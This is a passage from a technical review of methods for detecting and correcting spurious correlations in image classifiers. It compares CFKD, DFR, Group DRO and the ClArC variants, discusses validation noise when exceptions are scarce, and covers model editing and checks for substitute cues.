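These counts describe the data, not what a network will learn from it. A network trained on enough iguanas may learn to tell a cheek shield from an eyespot. That is another reason to prefer the iguanas here, since eyespots are good evidence for a peacock and there is no need to discourage their use.

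### Collecting images in uncommon settings

Kattakinda and Feizi (2021) made an early attempt to collect such exceptions on a large scale in *FOCUS*, a dataset unrelated to the Focus score. Searching for an object's name alone mostly returns the object in its usual surroundings, so they added the setting to the query, as in "bird indoors". Paid workers then checked and labelled the results. About 21,000 of 37,000 images remained, showing ten kinds of object with labels for location, weather and time of day.

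Eight well-known classifiers were 15 to 20 percentage points less accurate in uncommon locations than in common ones, and 17 to 23 points less accurate in uncommon weather. The last layer of seven of these classifiers was then retrained on 70% of the images. The accuracy of a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, rose by 40 points on test images with one uncommon attribute and by 56 points on those with two. Before retraining, a ResNet-50 had classified a cat in water as a brown bear, and its Grad-CAM map showed little relevance on the cat's head. After retraining, it classified the image as "tabby cat", and the map showed relevance more accurately on the cat.

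These gains probably overstate how much the classifiers' reliance on context fell. The classifiers could output any of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and an output such as "seashore" counted as wrong. Training on images of only ten kinds of object may simply have made the last layer less likely to produce such outputs.

Searching for images that lack something is harder. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation*, note that CLIP has trouble with words like "not". An image search built on such a model may therefore return many images with tables for "classroom without tables". Describing what is there instead, for example "pupils sitting on the classroom floor", should work better.

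### Five ways to correct a classifier

The best evidence on corrections comes from *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026), which compared five methods on the same biased networks. Delzer and Bender divided the images into one group for each combination of class and spurious feature. In the peacock example, the four groups are spotted peacocks, spotless peacocks, spotted iguanas and spotless iguanas. The small groups, which break the usual pattern, are called minority groups.

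- Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) adds edited images. An image generator changes each picture just enough to change the classifier's answer, and a teacher, normally a human expert, decides whether the class has really changed. If it hasn't, the edited picture joins the training data with its original label.
- Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains only the last layer, on equal numbers of images from each group. It assumes that the earlier layers have already learned the defining pattern and that the last layer gives it too little weight.
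- Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) trains the whole network and gives more weight to the groups with the largest errors.
- P-ClArC finds a direction in the network's internal features that separates images with the spurious feature from images without it. It then gives every image the same value along that direction.
- RR-ClArC uses the same direction, but retrains the network with a penalty for being sensitive to it.

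Let a be the features of an image at some layer, v the direction (with length 1), and z the average features of images without the spurious feature. P-ClArC replaces a with

a − v(v · (a − z)).

RR-ClArC instead minimises

L + λ(g · v)²,

where L is the ordinary classification error, g is the gradient of the network's output with respect to a, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The second term is large when a small step along v would change the output a lot.

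Of these methods, CFKD is the closest to the remedies of Arias-Duart and colleagues. If drawing a spot on a picture of an iguana changes the classifier's answer to "peacock", the teacher marks that answer as wrong, and the spotted picture is added to the training data with the label "iguana". CFKD also needs no group labels, unlike the other methods. A mosaic review can help provide those labels, because once the reviewers have named a pattern, somebody can label images by whether they contain it.

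### Results with eight exceptions per group

Delzer and Bender deliberately made the task hard. For four of their five image collections, they used 800 images to train the models and 200 validation images to choose between versions of a model. In the symmetric design, the spurious feature appeared in 2% of one class and 98% of the other. In the asymmetric design, it appeared in half of one class and 2% of the other. Each minority group had eight training images and two validation images.

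The collections differed in how complicated the spurious feature was:

- Squares: the brightness of a small square, with the brightness of the background as the spurious feature.
- Smiling: smiling and unsmiling faces, with the opacity of a watermark.
- Blond: blond and other hair, with gender.
- Camelyon17: tissue with and without breast cancer, with a tint that depended on the hospital.
- Follicles: early and growing ovarian follicles, with their size. This collection kept its natural bias, and its smallest group had 93 training images.

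They trained a ResNet-18 on each. On symmetric Squares, the network classified every training image correctly, including the exceptions, but got only 1.8% right in its worst group of test images. It had memorised the exceptions without learning anything general from them. The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, over the four groups of test images. Methods that need group labels were given the true ones.

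| Images | Uncorrected | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 94.5 | 79.6 | 78.6 | 61.3 | 52.1 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 91.5 | 92.4 | 85.2 | 77.1 | 73.9 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 79.6 | 68.7 | 65.9 | 56.3 | 57.5 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | 86.6 | 80.5 | 65.6 | 64.0 | 58.2 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 | 79.1 | 74.5 | 74.4 | 73.0 | 73.1 |
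| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 | 87.2 | 78.6 | 77.1 | 77.2 | 76.9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 | 72.1 | 72.6 | 63.2 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 75.4 | 75.1 | 81.5 | 81.0 | 81.8 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 83.9 | 79.8 | 76.6 | 79.2 | 82.7 |

CFKD did best in six of the nine rows. It raised average accuracy across all nine from 64.7% to 84.1%, while DFR reached 68.8%. This is good evidence that adding images for missing combinations of class and pattern can reduce a bias, even when those images are edited copies of existing ones.

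CFKD's lead over the other methods is less certain. Bender was also the first author of the paper that introduced it. The teacher was a second network rather than a person. This network was trained on a version of the data with equal groups, so CFKD used information that the other methods did not have. DFR is meant to use images that the network has not seen, but here it reused eight training images per group. The network usually classified these perfectly, which left little error to learn from. On Follicles, where DFR had 93 images per group and the network initially classified 81.6% of them correctly, DFR came within about a point of CFKD. With a few hundred real exceptions, the simple method might be good enough.

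CFKD also failed once, on asymmetric Camelyon17, where average accuracy did not change and worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. The researchers could not determine why, because judging edited tissue images requires a pathologist.

### Why scarce exceptions make it hard to choose a model

Most corrections have settings, such as λ or the layer to work on, and people usually choose the ones that do best on the validation images. If a minority group has two validation images, its accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and one image changes the average accuracy over four groups by 12.5 points.

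Suppose a correction has achieved nothing and the network guesses on both minority groups of a symmetric set. It still has a 1 in 16 chance of getting all four validation images right. If someone tries 20 such settings and their results are independent, the probability that at least one gets all four right is about 72%.

The experiments contain several signs of this problem. On asymmetric Blond, P-ClArC did best at layer 1 on the validation images but at layer 6 on the test images. Delzer and Bender also repeated the corrections with group labels from SpRAy, which groups similar attribution maps. On symmetric Squares, SpRAy's labels were almost perfect, but RR-ClArC scored 86.8% with them and 79.6% with the true labels. Since the labels were so similar, this gap reflects the selection more than the labels. On Follicles, RR-ClArC with SpRAy's labels scored 68.8%, below the uncorrected network.

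SpRAy's labels were much worse for complicated features. Only 20% of the images it assigned to one minority group of symmetric Smiling belonged there, and it produced nothing usable for Blond. A person labeling images for a pattern that reviewers have already named should do better.

Setting aside some of the exceptions for validation before adding the rest to the training data helps in checking the retrained model. If the true accuracy is 80%, the standard error of the measured accuracy is 28 percentage points with two validation images and 4 with 100. Trying fewer settings also helps. Delzer and Bender suspect that Group DRO gave more consistent results than RR-ClArC partly because it had little to tune.

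### When the exceptions are missing altogether

Giving more weight to a minority group can't work if the training data has no images from that group. Liu and colleagues tested this with two versions of Waterbirds, one where about 95% of the training birds appear over their usual background and one where all of them do. The table shows percent accuracy on the worst group of test images.

| Method | 95% over usual background | 100% over usual background |
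|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 64.9 | 46.4 |
| More weight for small groups | 89.3 | 56.4 |
| Group DRO | 87.2 | 56.5 |
| DFR | 89.7 | 48.2 |
| SupER | 84.4 | 79.7 |

The paper's own method, SupER, uses no group labels. It uses CLIP's attribution maps for the word "bird" as a rough guide to which features concern the bird, and classifies the image from those features only. A network trained and tested on birds with the background removed reached 83.0% in the harder version, so SupER recovered most of the achievable performance.

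But SupER depends on a word that separates the object from the spurious feature. "Bird" separates a bird from its background. No word would separate a peacock's eyespots from the rest of the peacock, and "artwork" covers both the human figures and the wood. For biases like these, somebody has to find or make the missing images.

### When a classifier relies on several cues

Li and colleagues point out that rebalancing often requires knowing exactly which correlations will change, which is impractical when there are many. Correcting only some of them can also backfire. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) analyses this in a simple linear model. The defining pattern and each spurious cue add to the correct class's total when they agree with the label and subtract from it when they don't, and the classifier is right if the total is above zero.

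Suppose a bench's shape counts for 2, a park for 3 and wood for 1.5. The table shows the totals before and after retraining to remove one cue.

| Bench | Original | Wood no longer counts | Park no longer counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wooden, in a park | 6.5 | 5 | 3.5 |
| Metal, in a park | 3.5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Wooden, indoors | 0.5 | −1 | 3.5 |
| Metal, indoors | −2.5 | −1 | 0.5 |

Once the classifier stops using wood as a cue, it gets wooden benches indoors wrong, because the wood had compensated for the missing park. The worst total still improves, from −2.5 to −1. Alavi proves that, for the model in general, removing a cue can harm individual groups but never lowers accuracy in the worst group. Removing the strongest cues first is also the quickest way to get a classifier that is right in every group. In this example, removing the park cue is enough, even though the classifier still uses wood.

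In simulations, the predicted direction of change was right in 99.4% of 19,200 cases. Deep networks trained on images showed similar effects. The effects were weaker when the correction was partial. In simulations where half of the training examples were edited, only 35% of the predicted losses occurred.

Alavi also examined edited images that carry the wrong label, such as a picture in which an edit meant for the background has damaged the bench. Suppose the defining pattern agrees with the label in a share p of the images, and one spurious cue that agrees in a share q is still uncorrected. The model then tolerates such mistakes in up to

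(p − q) / (2p − 1)

of the edited images before it fails in some group. With p at 0.95 and q at 0.90, the limit is about 5.6%. If no spurious cue is left, q becomes 0.5 and the limit rises to 50%. In an extreme case, where every training example agreed perfectly with the spurious cues, a single mislabelled edit among 1,000 drove accuracy in the worst group to zero. Weight penalties that stop the model from fitting every example restored some tolerance. Anyone who adds edited images should have a person check a random sample of them.

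### Editing the network instead of the data

Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, avoid full retraining by making a small, targeted change to a trained network's weights. They need a picture with the spurious feature and a cleaned copy without it. A layer of the network multiplies its incoming features k by its weights W to produce an output. The edit changes the weights so that k*, the features of the picture with the pattern, leads to the output that the cleaned copy produced:

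W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ.

C summarises the features that the layer normally receives and keeps the edit from disturbing them too much. The procedure then looks for the Λ that brings the output closest to that of the cleaned copy. It chooses the layer by using a form of integrated gradients to trace the difference between the two predictions through the network. It repeats the edit until the difference is small enough or overall accuracy drops by more than a set amount.

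One test used photographs of skin lesions, in which coloured patches appear only beside benign lesions. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Classifier | All test images | Benign, no patch | Benign, patch | Difference caused by patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 79.0 | 61.5 | 87.5 | 26.0 |
| Retrained on 20 cleaned images | 80.5 | 53.0 | 64.5 | 11.5 |
| Edited with 10 cleaned images | 80.0 | 61.0 | 62.5 | 1.5 |

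The edit almost removed the effect of the patch by lowering accuracy on images with patches, but the classifier was no better at recognising benign lesions without patches. Editing therefore looks more suitable for a shared bias, where the aim is to stop the network from using a pattern, than for a missing bias, where the network has to learn other evidence for the class.

Yang and colleagues also tried P-ClArC on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images, after planting a pattern in one class. Accuracy on that class's images without the pattern fell from 94% to 17%. Delzer and Bender improved average accuracy with the same method in all nine of their tests, perhaps because they retrained the later layers after changing the features. The outcome appears to depend heavily on how the method is applied.

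### Checking the retrained classifier

None of these studies began with a mosaic, so someone who corrects a bias found with mosaics will have to check the result. The checks suggested below draw on the studies.

1. Build fresh mosaics for the same pair of classes, from images that neither the old nor the new classifier trained on. Compare the relevance on outer images with and without the pattern, and on target images with and without it.
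2. Measure accuracy separately for each combination of class and pattern. For peacocks and iguanas, this means four numbers, each from at least 100 images if possible.
3. Measure overall accuracy on images like those the classifier will meet in use.
4. Search for a substitute cue, which the network may have adopted in place of the old one.

It also helps to train a second network on the original data with different random starting weights. If this network differs from the original network as much as the corrected one does, the new images may have had no effect.

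Overall accuracy can fall even when retraining has corrected a bias. In the original peacock data, a classifier that looked only for a spot would be right for 90% of the images, but only for 50% if all four groups were equally large. A classifier that was right for 85% of every group would score 85% in both cases, so correcting the bias would lower accuracy on the original data by five points. On the easier version of Waterbirds, SupER's average accuracy was also lower than that of ordinary training (87.3% compared with 90.7%), although its accuracy on the worst group was far higher. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the exceptions occur in use and how serious a mistake would be.

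### Why a higher Focus score proves little

Arias-Duart and colleagues found that the Focus score generally rises with a classifier's accuracy, so extra training images may raise it for every pair of classes, whether or not the bias has changed. A higher score for the suspicious pair after retraining is evidence of a change in the bias only if the rise is clearly larger than the rise for other pairs.

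The score can also rise while the false evidence stays the same. Suppose two peacocks in a mosaic have 40 units of relevance each, a spotted iguana has 40 and a spotless one has 10, for a score of 80/130, or 0.62. If retraining doubles the relevance on the peacocks and doesn't change the relevance on the iguanas, the score rises to 160/210, or 0.76, even though the spot counts as much as before.

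Reusing the old mosaics is also a problem because some of them scored low by chance, and those scores will tend to rise with any new network. For a missing bias, the relevance on the formerly empty quadrant is more informative than the score.

The most serious possibility is that the network has learned to recognise the new images themselves. If all 800 additional iguanas come from one zoo, the network can learn that a glass enclosure means "iguana". It would then score well on mosaics made with other pictures from that zoo, but a spotted iguana on a rock would still look like a peacock to it. The fresh test images should therefore come from a different source than the added ones. Edited or generated images carry a similar risk, because a network may pick up traces of the editing that people can't see. Editing some images of both classes in the same way should reduce this risk.

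### Searching for a substitute cue

New cues can arise by accident, particularly in small datasets. When Delzer and Bender selected images for their training sets, the tissue pictures partly covered by a black bar all happened to be in the healthy class. SpRAy often grouped the Blond pictures by background colour instead of gender.

Ranking all pairs of classes again, not only the corrected pair, may reveal a new shared bias. Mosaics will not reveal a cue that occurs in only one class, so this search also needs tests that change the image. Detect, a system by Chen and colleagues that alters one visible property at a time, could list the properties that influence the old classifier and those that influence the new one. Properties that appear only on the new classifier's list are candidates for new biases.

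Alavi combines the search with the correction in a loop called PEEL:

1. Propose edits that might change a spurious cue, such as a new background, and discard those that seem to alter the object.
2. Measure how far each edit moves the class scores, compared with edits known to be irrelevant.
3. Have a person check a sample of the edits that matter, and drop any type with too many mistakes.
4. Retrain on the edited images and return to the second step. Stop when no edit moves the scores more than the irrelevant ones do.

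The loop uses scores instead of counting changed answers because two cues may together outweigh the defining pattern even if neither changes the answer alone. Counting could therefore end the loop too early. When image generators produced all the edits, the procedure did better than ordinary training on five of six benchmarks, but not as well as with exact edits. The procedure can only find cues that a person or program has proposed.

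### When to leave a bias alone

Chen and colleagues call a feature spurious if changing it moves the classifier's score by more than a set amount but can't change the correct label. By that definition, the road beside a fire hydrant is spurious, since replacing it with a lawn wouldn't change the correct label. The definition is useful for finding cues but too strict for deciding which ones to remove.

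Kattakinda and Feizi note that people also rely on context when an object is partly hidden or lacks detail, but ignore it when they can see clearly what the object is. They object to classifiers that use context indiscriminately. This suggests testing the classifier on clearly visible objects in unusual settings. If it still recognises them, the context is probably a harmless aid for difficult pictures, and removing it could make the classifier worse. Similarly, in Alavi's model, a remaining cue does no harm once the defining pattern outweighs it.

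A lack of data may also be a reason to leave a bias alone. If only a handful of images are exceptions to the bias, nobody can tell whether a correction has worked, and some corrections in these studies made the classifiers worse. Until more images are available, it may be safer to leave the classifier as it is, record the bias, and have a person handle the kinds of images the bias affects.
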